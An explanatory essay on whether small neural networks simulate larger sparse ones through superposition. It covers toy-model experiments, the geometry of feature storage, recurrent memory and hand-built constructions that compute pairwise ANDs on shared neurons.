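# Whether small neural networks can simulate larger ones by reusing their neurons

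## The idea that a small network can act as a larger one

An artificial neural network is a sequence of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is the ReLU, max(0, x), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Training adjusts the weights but leaves the number of neurons fixed. According to the superposition hypothesis, a trained network represents many more properties of its input than it has neurons, and it can do this because only a few of those properties are present in any one input.

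The strongest version of this idea comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), a group mostly at the AI company Anthropic. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, they proposed that the networks people train are "in some sense noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". In the imagined larger network, or simulated network, every property has its own neuron, and most neurons are inactive most of the time. The real network, or host network, is supposed to do the same work with fewer neurons and some added noise.

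### Cars and dogs on the same neurons

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, by reading its weights. In one of the later middle layers they found a neuron that detects cars. It responds to wheels at the bottom of the image area it covers and car windows at the top. The next layer has no such neuron and instead spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. They argued that it saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place.

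A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "there is a car here". A layer of n neurons produces n numbers, which define a point in n-dimensional space. A feature usually corresponds to a direction in that space, which is the mix of neurons that becomes active when the feature is present. Cars and dogs are sparse features, because most pictures contain neither. A dog neuron that also fires for cars is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated features. InceptionV1 has another neuron that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When a car makes the dog direction look slightly active, that error is called interference.

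The word "feature" is hard to define precisely. Elhage and colleagues preferred to define a feature as a property that would reliably get its own neuron in a sufficiently large network, though they admit that this working definition is slightly circular. It also depends on the larger network being simulated, so anyone who counts features is already assuming something about what that network would look like.

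Sharing one number between two features can produce less error than dropping one of them. Suppose a network has to pass two features, car and dog, each either 0 or 1, through a single number h = car − dog. The next layer reads the car as ReLU(h) and the dog as ReLU(−h). A car alone gives h = 1 and a dog alone gives h = −1, so both are read correctly. The scheme fails only when both are present, because then h = 0 and both readings are 0. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate the error in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If each feature appears independently with probability p, the total squared error averages 2p² with sharing and p if the network keeps the car and drops the dog. At p = 0.01, these errors are 0.0002 and 0.01. Sharing gives the smaller error whenever p is below one half.

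The ReLU matters as much as the sparsity. At p = 0.01, the ReLU readout accounts for about 99% of each feature's variance, while the best purely linear readout accounts for exactly half, no matter how rare the features become.

### Why high-dimensional space has room

Two pieces of mathematics make it plausible that the trick scales beyond one number and two features.

The first is about angles. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles to one another. If the angles only need to be close to right angles, so that the cosine between any two directions stays below some small ε, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with n. A thousand neurons can therefore represent ten thousand directions with little overlap. At least one pair must overlap by 0.030 or more, according to the Welch bound, and randomly chosen directions typically overlap by about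 1/√n, or 0.032.

Small overlaps still add up. Suppose k features are active at strength 1 and their random overlaps with some inactive feature have random signs. The false signal on the inactive feature is then typically about √(k/n). With n = 1,000 and ten active features, it is 0.1, which a threshold easily separates from a true signal of 1. With 250 active features, it is 0.5, and the threshold starts to fail. The size of the false signal depends much more on how many features are active together than on how many are stored.

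The second piece is compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a long list of numbers from fewer measurements than the list has entries. This is impossible in general, but it becomes possible when all but k of the m entries are zero, because a solver can search for the sparsest list that fits the measurements. Suitable measurements need to number only on the order of k log(m/k). With a million possible features and ten active, that is roughly 115, ignoring constant factors. Using a single fixed linear map to read every feature on every such input takes many more measurements. The bounds Shi and colleagues collect for this case grow roughly as k², which gives between 500 and 1,400 in this example, again ignoring constant factors.

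Neither result establishes what a network can do. A layer of neurons applies a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, and it doesn't search for the sparsest explanation. Well-spread directions are also not always enough to tell inputs apart. Three directions in a plane at 120° to one another are as far apart as they can be, but they sum to zero, so an input with all three features equally active has the same representation as an input with none.

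Sparse recovery worked on a learned representation well before anyone tried it on the internals of large language models. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) studied word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program learns for each word from the words that appear near it. "Tie" has one embedding but several senses: a garment, a drawn match, and to fasten. They proved, under a statistical model of text, that a word's embedding is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have had separately, with weights determined by how often each sense occurs. To test this, they merged pairs of unrelated words into artificial ambiguous words and retrained the embeddings. With a handful of merged pairs, the learned vector matched the predicted sum with a cosine similarity of about 0.9.

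They then ran the process backwards, recovering about 2,000 basic directions from 300-dimensional embeddings, with each word a combination of at most five. From here on, n is the dimension of the embeddings (300), m is the number of directions (about 2,000) and k is the maximum number of directions per word (5). Most of the directions had a recognisable topic, and those for "tie" included clothing, sports results and electrical wiring. The last one or two directions listed for a word were often mistakes.

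### Storing is not computing

Word embeddings show that training can represent many meanings in few dimensions, but they are entries in a table, and looking one up involves no calculation. To simulate a larger network, a small network must also apply nonlinear functions to features that share neurons, producing new features for the next layer.

A code can store features accurately on average and still make a particular computation impossible. The car-and-dog code stores both features with 99% accuracy, but it gives h = 0 for a picture of a dog sitting in a car, the same value it gives for an empty street. The next layer therefore cannot detect a dog in a car.

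The same gap appears in general results. For certain families of logical tasks, the width needed to store the answers grows with the logarithm of the number of answers, while the width needed to compute them grows roughly with the square root. Computation in superposition therefore needs its own evidence. Elhage and colleagues provided some by training a small network that computes absolute values on shared neurons, but they said it was unclear how far their toy results carry over to real networks.

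### Different work on different inputs

According to the hypothesis, the same neurons do different jobs for different inputs. Each neuron's weights stay the same, but different inputs activate different features, so the neuron becomes part of different patterns of activity. For example, a neuron that responds to dogs may also respond to cars, so its activity alone is ambiguous, but its activity together with that of a dozen particular other neurons can mean "car".

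*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) reports something similar in attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. The prompts listed facts about which links exist between three points and asked about one of those facts. The researchers measured how a model's early activations differ between "read fact 1" and "read fact 2", then added that difference to the activations without changing the written question. Two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, then answered about fact 2 when the question was about fact 1, on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed. The later heads had changed what they respond to. In two heads tracked in each model, the share of the response that depended on fact 2 rose by 79 and 97 percentage points in Gemma, and by 69 and 92 in Qwen.

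So fixed parts can take on different roles as the internal context changes. Simulation requires this, but it also requires much more. An attention head is much bigger than a neuron, and "report the fact in question" may well be a single operation applied in two different places. The experiment also doesn't count functions, so it can't show whether the model computes more of them than it has parts.

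### Several tasks, one computation

A more ordinary way to get a lot out of few neurons is to use the same components for different tasks, as a program can use one sorting routine for both names and dates. This is easy to confuse with superposition. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reports an example in GPT-2 Medium, an early language model from OpenAI. One task gives two names, repeats one of them and asks for the other ("Robert gave a ring to..."). The other lists coloured objects and asks for the colour of one. In both tasks, some attention heads detect that a word has occurred before, and this steers later heads that copy a word into the answer. Among the most important 2% of heads for each task, 25 of 32 were the same.

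The model did well on the names task and badly on the colours task. In the names task, certain heads make the copying heads ignore particular words. These heads were also active in the colours task, but their signal was muddled. When the researchers adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the names task, accuracy on colours rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. This is better evidence of a common mechanism than the overlap figure, because the change also affected later heads in the way expected from the names circuit.

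Newer studies report similar reuse. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes a small set of neurons that is used for arithmetic in symbols, code and word problems. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), two ways of prompting for the same task shared, on average, 73% of one class of attention heads.

None of this supports the superposition hypothesis, which requires different circuits to share the same neurons. The simulated network would also use one copying circuit, with its own neurons, for both names and colours.

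Overlap figures can also mislead because parts that every task needs will appear in every circuit, whether or not the tasks share a method. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. When they treated whole attention heads and whole blocks of neurons as the parts, circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Even unrelated tasks, such as addition and science questions, overlapped heavily. Performance on a task fell almost as much when they disabled another task's circuit as when they disabled its own.

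At the level of single neurons the overlap nearly vanished, except between two closely related sets of science questions. That looks bad for the idea that unrelated computations share neurons. I would not put much weight on it, though,

 because a neuron counted as part of a task's circuit only if it mattered on at least half of the examples, and such neurons made up about 4% of the circuit on a typical example. A neuron that helps a little on many unrelated inputs, which is what superposition predicts, would mostly escape the count.

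### Why a polysemantic neuron proves little

Polysemantic neurons are very common. Lawrence Chan's post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 explain the 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model, in which short explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them. Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, since with more features than neurons some neurons must take part in several features, but the presence of polysemantic neurons doesn't establish that a network uses superposition.

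Suppose two neurons, before any ReLU, represent two features, "car" and "dog", with one neuron for each. After a 45° rotation, one neuron carries (car + dog)/√2 and the other carries (car − dog)/√2. Both neurons now respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the two neurons still hold only two features, and the feature directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere and rotating back recovers each one perfectly. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the feature directions, which must overlap while still allowing one decoder to recover every feature to within a stated error.

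*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives a more natural example. A network can multiply x by y by approximating (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtracting. Its neurons respond to mixtures of x and y because the method uses their sum and difference. The post also lists other sources of polysemanticity, including features that do not correspond to directions and dense codes resembling binary numbers, in which individual features hardly exist. Random starting weights can also put several features on one neuron even when the network has enough neurons to represent them separately. Chan still thinks that superposition probably causes a substantial part of the polysemanticity in real models, but this is a judgement that looking at single neurons cannot confirm.

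### What a simulation would have to do

A convincing case for simulation must first show that the small network computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. Storing more features than neurons is not enough. The functions must also differ from one another, which excludes rotated features and a single routine reused in many places.

The error must also have a bound, because any network computes any function if the permitted error is large enough. Anyone claiming that a small network simulates a larger one therefore has to state how many features may be active at once, how large the interference then becomes, and whether the bound holds for every such input or only on average.

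Simulating a deep network is harder because each layer of the host receives the interference left by the one before. If that interference grows at every layer, the simulation fails after a few layers, even if the first was accurate. A deep simulation therefore needs either computations that leave no error or an error-correction step that shrinks the interference and keeps the signal.

A mathematician can choose weights that make a small network imitate a large one, but this doesn't show that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, ever finds such weights. Finding a function in a trained network's activations isn't enough to show this either. Shi and colleagues point out that suitable networks with random weights already contain the logical AND of every pair of inputs in a form that a well-chosen linear map can read. Since these networks are untrained, a test of a trained network has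 to show that its later layers use the functions an observer can read out.

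## Storing five features in two dimensions

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network, so it is hard to check whether the network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the features. They generated artificial inputs, trained very small networks on them and read the weights to see whether and how the networks represented each feature.

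In their first experiments, a network receives a list of m feature values, squeezes it into n numbers, with n smaller than m, and has to rebuild the list. The list x stands for the activity of the simulated network, with one entry per feature. The n numbers in the middle are all that the host network can hold. The whole network is

x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights with n rows and m columns. Column i, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i. Multiplying x by W adds up the directions of the active features, each scaled by its value, to give the stored numbers h = Wx. Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, and it serves as the readout. Multiplying h by Wᵀ gives how far h points along each feature's direction. The model then adds the bias b, which holds one constant per feature, and applies the ReLU to get the rebuilt list x'.

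Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ)²

The first sum runs over the inputs and the second over the features. Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, which sets how heavily an error on that feature counts. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others, and an active feature takes a random value between 0 and 1.

### Two features on one dimension

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension, with W = [1, −1] and b = 0. This is the earlier car-and-dog code, but with values between 0 and 1.

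The input (0.7, 0) is stored as h = 0.7. The readout gives 0.7 and −0.7, and the ReLU turns this into (0.7, 0), which matches the input. The input (0.7, 0.5) is stored as h = 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The readout gives 0.2 and −0.2, and the ReLU turns this into (0.2, 0), so both features come out 0.5 too low. For any pair of values, both outputs are too low by the smaller of the two inputs.

If each feature is active 1% of the time, then out of 10,000 inputs about 9,801 contain neither feature, 198 contain exactly one, and one contains both. The network reconstructs only that last input incorrectly. If the two features are equally important, sharing a dimension again gives a lower average loss than dropping one of them, about 0.00003 instead of 0.0033.

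### From a right angle to a pentagon

Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with five features of differing importance and two dimensions, so each feature's direction is an arrow in a plane. When the features are dense, the two most important ones get arrows at right angles and the network ignores the other three. When each feature is active 20% of the time, the four most important features form two antipodal pairs, whose arrows point in opposite directions, and the network still ignores the fifth. When each is active 10% of the time, the network represents all five, and their arrows form a pentagon.

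The ReLU explains the order. As in the two-feature example, a second feature on the same line causes no error unless both occur together. A fifth feature can't avoid error in this way, because in n dimensions at most 2n directions can all lie at right angles or wider to one another, and two antipodal pairs already reach that limit in a plane.

In a regular pentagon of arrows of length 1, a feature of strength 1 produces a false reading of 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and −0.81 on the two arrows further away. The ReLU removes the −0.81 but not the 0.31. A negative bias can remove the 0.31, but it also lowers the true reading, so the arrows have to be longer to compensate. If the bias cancelled the false reading completely and the arrows were long enough to keep a value of 1 intact, a value of 0.5 would shrink to 0.28. The trained networks instead have a slight negative bias, which leaves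 some interference.

A network without the ReLU never does any of this. Its loss, in a slightly simplified setting, is the sum of two terms:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first term falls as more features get a direction of full length. The second term is interference. It squares the overlap, so a negative overlap adds as much to the loss as a positive one of the same size. Without a ReLU, representing more than n features therefore never lowers the loss, and the network stores the n most important ones at any sparsity. With a ReLU and very sparse features, almost all of the loss comes from inputs with one active feature. On those inputs the interference term becomes Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)², which is zero whenever the overlap plus the bias is zero or negative.

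The pattern also appeared in more than two dimensions, with 20 features in 5 dimensions and with 80 features in 20. In the 20-feature case, the less important features overlapped first, and the most important ones overlapped only as the features became sparser.

### A sudden switch

In these experiments, a feature is ignored, shares a dimension, or gets a dimension to itself, and the change from one of these states to another looks abrupt. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, meaning only that the best weights change discontinuously. To isolate it, they returned to two features and one dimension, held the first feature's importance at 1, and varied both the sparsity and the second feature's importance, the latter from 0.1 to 10. They trained ten networks at each setting, discarded the worst, and averaged the results of the rest. The map of outcomes had the same kind of sharp boundaries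 as a map calculated by comparing the loss of three candidate sets of weights: [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1].

Let p be the probability that each feature is active, and let the second feature have importance I, no greater than 1. Sharing gives a loss of (1 + I)p²/6. Dropping the second feature and always guessing its average value gives a loss of I(p/3 − p²/4). The two losses are equal at p = 4I/(2 + 5I). For equally important features, sharing has the lower loss when each is active less than 57% of the time. If the second feature is one tenth as important, that threshold falls to 16%. The two solutions have different weights, so as p drops below the threshold, the best weight on the second feature jumps from 0 to −1.

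Real training can find weights other than the three fixed ones. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, leaving out the bias. He found that some of the transitions are smooth, and that when both features are common and important, another solution gives them nearly the same weight and the network confuses them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reproduced the maps and found that they look quite different with other nonlinear functions. The switch does occur in this model, but where it occurs depends on details that nobody knows for a large network.

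### How many features fit, and which ones share

With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature receives:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Ŵᵢ is the direction of feature i scaled to length 1. The denominator adds up how strongly all the features, including i, project onto that direction. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and a member of an antipodal pair scores 1/2. As sparsity rose, the scores clustered at fractions that correspond to regular shapes, rather than falling smoothly. These included 2/3 for a triangle, 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/8 for an eight-cornered solid. The average stayed at 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity, which makes sense because antipodal pairs fit the most features without positive overlap.

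The paper warns that these shapes may be partly a quirk of the toy model. The capacity result matters more for the simulation hypothesis. Doubling the number of dimensions only doubled the number of features learned, which is far below the exponential number of nearly perpendicular directions in high-dimensional space. This is because p is fixed, so adding features also increases the number active at once. Compressed sensing gives a ceiling of roughly 1/(p log(1/p)) features per dimension, or about 22 at p = 0.01, ignoring constant factors.

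Which features share dimensions depends on which ones occur together. In one experiment, a network with ten dimensions stored 20 features in two sets of ten, and all the features in a set were active or inactive together. Training gave the features within each set nearly perpendicular directions, leaving the overlap between features from different sets. This is a clear small example of reuse, because the same ten dimensions hold ten features for one kind of input and ten others for another. When two features never occurred together, training tended to place them in opposite directions.

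Elhage and colleagues started with five equal features arranged in a pentagon, each active 5% of the time, and made one feature rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the lowest-loss solution dropped it and arranged the other four in two antipodal pairs. Gradient descent missed the lowest-loss solution in many training runs, so the researchers had to fit each network several times and keep the best result.

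Some inputs can also produce large errors even when the average error is low. An attacker who can change the input by a tenth of its typical size can shift many overlapping features slightly at once, so that their small errors add up on a single target. Vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition emerged, and it was closely correlated with the number of features per dimension.

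### Holding features until they are needed

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a hidden state, a fixed-size set of numbers, from each step to the next. Any input that will be used later has to stay in the state while new ones arrive. In *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands*, Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects storage.

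Their networks had to output each input after a fixed delay. With a delay of 0, the task is the same as the one above. With a delay of 2, the state must hold the current input and the two before it, and track the age of each so that it comes out at the right step. Each feature therefore needs a different direction for each age, which makes three directions for a delay of 2.

With five features, each active on 1% of steps, and a two-dimensional state, the best of 100 trained networks kept the following:

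| Delay in steps | Features kept | Directions in the state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 |

The number of features falls quickly, with hardly any change in the number of directions. At a delay of 3, the network dropped a second feature that would have brought the total to eight. Storing it for only part of the delay would not have helped, because a feature that fades before its output step does not reduce the loss.

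The ReLU again makes room for the extra features. It sets the output to zero for any state that points away from the readout direction, so half of the plane can hold features without affecting the output. In the sparse case, the networks pack stored features into this half and move each one onto the readout direction when it is time to output it. Two stored features can still add up to a state that resembles a third, but only if both are active within the same short window.

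Sharma and colleagues tested how often training finds this arrangement. They trained 1,000 networks at each of twelve combinations of delay and sparsity, using a single input feature and a two-dimensional state, and applied a rough test for the expected geometry. Between 8.2% and 31.4% of the networks with a ReLU in the recurrent step passed. The analysed geometry therefore describes good solutions, but most of these runs did not reach it. The pass rate was 20.6% to 53.5% for a simpler type with a ReLU only at the output, and 11.4% to 30.8% for fully linear networks, which have a different expected geometry.

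Networks are unusually hard to train in two dimensions, which may partly explain this. In every one of 1,000 networks with a 100-dimensional state, 75 features and a delay of 2, the waiting features pointed away from the readouts on average. Some of these networks still failed to output the right feature on time. The researchers eliminated this failure by replacing the ReLU with a version that lets a little of the negative signal through, which allowed training to correct it.

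In all of these experiments, the network outputs an earlier input unchanged. Sharma and colleagues leave for future work any tasks that require transforming the input, so their result adds to what is known about storage but not about computation.

### Absolute values on shared neurons

Elhage and colleagues moved towards computation by applying a ReLU to the middle layer, which turns its dimensions into neurons. With ten features and five neurons, training gave each neuron one feature when the features were common. When they were very rare, it gave each feature a different one of the ten possible pairs of neurons. But a network that only has to copy its input doesn't need a ReLU in the middle. When the middle layer had a bias, training made it positive, which kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU leaves its input unchanged.

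So they chose a task that needs the ReLU. Inputs now range from −1 to 1, and the network must output the absolute value of each one:

h = ReLU(W₁x), y' = ReLU(W₂h + b)

W₁ and W₂ are separate tables of weights. Computing one absolute value takes two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first neuron is active when x is positive, and the second when x is negative. A network with three features and six neurons learned exactly this arrangement.

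The main test had 100 features and 40 neurons. With two neurons dedicated to each feature, the network could compute only 20 absolute values. The larger network it simulates would need 200 neurons to compute all 100. The table shows what the network learned as the features became rarer.

| Chance that a feature is active | Average number active at once | What the neurons do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Each serves one feature |
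| 0.3 | 30 | Each serves one feature |
| 0.1 | 10 | A few are slightly shared |
| 0.03 | 3 | A small number are heavily shared, among unimportant features |
| 0.01 | 1 | More are shared |
| 0.003 | 0.3 | The shared neurons serve still more features |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | All are heavily shared |

The middle column shows that the network in the last row, where every neuron is heavily shared, almost never has to compute two absolute values at once. About 90% of its inputs are empty, and 95% of the rest contain a single active feature.

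Each feature's importance weight is 0.8 times the previous one's, so the top 20 features, which 40 neurons can handle without sharing, carry almost 99% of the total importance. The first neurons to be shared handle features from the remaining 1%.

A neuron shared by two features can give a wrong output for one of them. Suppose one neuron serves the positive side of feature a and the negative side of feature b, with input weights 1 and −1 and output weights 1 and 1. When a = 1 and b = 0, the neuron sends 1 to both outputs. This is right for a, but the output for b should be 0, so the error is as large as the correct signal. When a = 0 and b = −1, the neuron again sends 1 to both outputs, which is right for b and wrong for a.

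In a network with only a little sharing, Elhage and colleagues found a lopsided arrangement instead. Their example neuron has input weights 2 and −½ and output weights ½ and 2. When b = −1, the neuron's activity is 0.5, so the output for b receives the correct 1 and the output for a receives only 0.25. When a = 1, the activity is 2, so the output for a receives the correct 1 but the output for b receives 4. This error is large, but it is concentrated in one output. A second neuron removes it by strongly lowering the output for b in just those cases, and the final ReLU turns the negative result into 0. However, this can also erase a true value of b when both features are active. The network contained two such pairs of neurons and a few small weights that the researchers could not fully explain.

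### How far this supports the hypothesis

The absolute-value network is the paper's only evidence that a network can compute on shared neurons. Unlike a hand-built example, it shows that ordinary gradient descent can find a shared solution to a task that requires the nonlinear function.

The absolute-value experiment is much weaker as evidence of capacity. It relies on pictures of the weights, and Elhage and colleagues don't count how many of the 100 absolute values the network computes within a stated error. They point out that the loss can't be compared across sparsity levels, because changing the sparsity changes the task. They could have avoided that problem by comparing the network, at one fixed sparsity, with one that computes 20 absolute values and guesses the rest.

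The task is also easy in several respects. Each output depends on a single input, so the network never has to combine two features, as it would to detect a dog in a car. Each of the 100 features has its own input and output, and only the layer between them is small. The task does not test a deep host network, whose layers would have to work on features that already overlap.

Three outside groups, at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, reported replications alongside the paper. The results they list all concern storage, so they add no support for the computing experiment.

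Elhage and colleagues link their toy network to real networks by pointing out similarities. In the toy network, many neurons have a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for several others. Such a neuron seems to respond to one feature if one examines only its strongest responses, and to several if one also examines the weaker ones. Researchers had already reported neurons like this in language models. InceptionV1 also has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are presumably rarer. Both observations fit the hypothesis, but other causes of polysemantic neurons could produce them too.

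The paper lists two questions as unsolved, namely whether the absolute value is a typical or an unusual case of computation in superposition, and which kinds of computation can share neurons. Later researchers studied these questions by hand-building networks that combine pairs of features and by training more networks that compute one simple function per input.

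## Computing every pairwise AND with few neurons

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) examines how few neurons a network needs to combine features in pairs. The absolute-value task did not require combining features.

Hänni and colleagues study a task they call universal AND. The input is m features, each 0 or 1, of which at most k are 1 at once. One layer of n neurons must make the AND of every pair readable, where the AND of two features is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. There are m' = m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 features give 499,500 ANDs.

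The ANDs are "readable" if, for each pair, some fixed weighted sum of the neurons' activities comes within ε of the right answer on every permitted input. The car-and-dog code from earlier would fail this test because its readout needs a ReLU. A later layer can build on readings this accurate, because if two of them are each within ε of 0 or 1, then ReLU(first + second − 1) is within 2ε of their AND. A linear readout also needs no extra neurons, since the next layer can absorb it into its input weights.

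ANDs are a good test case because every other yes/no function of two features x and y can be calculated from x, y and x AND y. For example, "x or y" is x + y − (x AND y), and "exactly one of x and y" (XOR) is x + y − 2(x AND y).

### One neuron per pair

The direct solution gives each pair its own neuron, which computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The sum inside the ReLU is −1 when neither feature is active, 0 when one is, and 1 when both are, so the neuron outputs exactly the AND.

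For 1,000 features this takes 499,500 neurons, and nearly all of them are inactive. If three features are active, only three neurons fire. A smaller host network has to simulate this direct solution.

### Sharing the neurons

The shared construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weight 1 for the features in the subset and 0 for the rest. Every neuron has a bias of −1, so its activity is the number of active features in its subset minus one, or zero if none are active. A neuron fires when at least two features in its subset are active, but its activity doesn't show which ones. The readout for the AND of a pair averages the activity of all the neurons whose subsets contain both features.

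Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron connects to each feature with probability q = 0.1. Any pair of features then shares about 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 100 neurons. Suppose also that only the features car, dog and rain are active.

| Pair to read | Right answer | Average reading | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car and dog | 1 | 1.10 | About 10 of the 100 neurons also connect to rain, so their activity is 2 instead of 1 |
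| Car and cat | 0 | 0.20 | About 19 of the 100 also connect to dog or rain, so they fire |
| Cat and tree | 0 | 0.03 | About 3 of the 100 connect to two or more of the active features |

A threshold at one half gives the right answer in all three cases. The layer computes about 50 ANDs per neuron.

Any one of these neurons is a poor detector. A neuron connected to car and cat fires wrongly on this input 19% of the time, and its false signal is then at least as large as a true one. Averaging over 100 neurons with different subsets turns an occasional error of 1 into a steady error of about 0.2, which typically varies by 0.04 from one pair to the next. There are about half a trillion combinations of inputs and pairs like car and cat, and the error will still exceed one half in a tiny fraction of them, so a guarantee that covers every input requires more neurons.

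Averaging can't remove the 0.2. For a pair with one active member, the average reading is (k − 1)q, so with ten active features it would be 0.9, almost what a true AND should give. A smaller q lowers this error but also leaves fewer neurons to average over. Cutting q to 0.01 while keeping 100 neurons per pair takes a million neurons, twice as many as the direct solution needs. In general, q and the error can shrink only as fast as 1/√n, so the width has to grow as 1/ε² to reach an error of ε.

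These averages don't depend on the number of features. The same 10,000 neurons would give the same average readings for a million features and half a trillion pairs. Adding features only makes it harder to ensure that every pair works on every input, and ensuring that requires the width to grow only very slowly with the number of features.

### What the proven widths mean

Hänni and colleagues prove that when each feature arrives on its own input and k is fixed, a width on the order of log⁸ m/ε² is enough for large m. The logarithms come from guaranteeing that no pair ends up with too few neurons, which the proof does by setting q to log² m/√n, so that every pair gets about log⁴ m neurons.

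A power of a logarithm becomes tiny compared with m²/2 only when m is very large. Shi and colleagues point out that log₂⁸ of a million is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰. With a tolerance of ε = 0.1, the formula then gives 2.5 trillion neurons, while one neuron per pair takes only half a trillion. For 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, the proof's value of q would be 0.99, so nearly every neuron would connect to nearly every feature. These figures are not actual requirements, because the theorem leaves out a constant factor, and the example above works on almost all inputs with far fewer neurons. The bound describes how the width grows but is almost no help in estimating the width needed at a particular size.

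### When the inputs already overlap

In a deep network, the features that reach a layer may already be in superposition. The layer then receives n numbers in which m features overlap, instead of m separate inputs. Hänni and colleagues multiply together two weight matrices, one that reads each feature from these numbers and one that sends it to its neurons. Both steps are linear, so the resulting matrix performs both.

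Each reading now has an extra interference error of roughly 1/√n, and a neuron connected to mq features adds up mq of these errors. If their signs are random, the total is about √(mq/n). With q near 1/√n, this stays small only while m is well below n^1.5, so the width n must exceed about m^(2/3). Up to logarithmic factors, the paper's abstract gives this width, while a theorem in the main text gives a smaller one, √m/ε². For a million features, m^(2/3) is 10,000 and √m is 1,000.

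Such small widths are possible because the list of functions is fixed in advance. The square-root limit mentioned earlier, from Adler and Shavit's *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), applies to layer designs that must work for any chosen list of ANDs.

Overlapping inputs also make an AND harder to read than the features it combines. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many dimensions a vector with random feature directions needs if a separate output unit reads each AND by comparing a weighted sum with a threshold. Their result measures storage rather than neuron sharing, since a million features would need half a trillion output units. But their formulas have exact constants. For large k and m = k⁴, reliably reading every feature takes 18k log k dimensions, and reading every pairwise AND takes 50k log k.

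The best threshold is a little above 1.5, the midpoint between one active feature and two. Inactive features vastly outnumber active ones, so the largest false readings are more extreme than the lowest true ones. In simulations with k = 1,024, all at the same width, a threshold adjusted for this computed every AND correctly in 3,984 of 4,096 trials, while a threshold of 1.5 did so in 2.

### Correcting errors between layers

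One layer of ANDs simulates only one layer of a larger network. In a deeper simulation, each neuron adds up the errors of many features from the previous layer, so the error can grow exponentially with depth.

Replacing a circuit with a single layer is practical only when the circuit has few layers. With a bias of −(r − 1), a neuron fires only when at least r features in its subset are active, and the same kind of readout then gives the AND of any r features. But a circuit with L layers of two-input gates can depend on 2^L features, and the width of the one-layer version grows exponentially with L.

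Hänni and colleagues instead put an error-correcting layer after each computing layer. It relies on the fact that every true value is 0 or 1, and it works in three steps:

1. It reads each feature from the noisy vector, getting values such as 0.97 or 0.03.
2. It adds each feature's value, multiplied by +1 or −1 at random, to a random set of about √(n/k) positions in a new vector.
3. It rounds each position to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.

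Without noise, every position would hold a whole number, because each active feature contributes 1 or −1 and inactive features contribute nothing. Rounding therefore removes the noise completely as long as it is smaller than 1/3. If a position receives 0.97 from an active feature and a total of 0.15 from all the others, rounding changes the sum from 1.12 to 1.

ReLUs can do this rounding. The function 3(ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)) is 0 up to 1/3, rises linearly to 1 at 2/3, and stays there. Eight ReLUs make a staircase that covers the range from −2 to 2.

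The step fails at a position if the noise exceeds 1/3. It also fails if three or more active features with the same sign use that position, since their sum lies beyond the end of the staircase. Each feature uses only a small share of the positions, so such collisions are rare.

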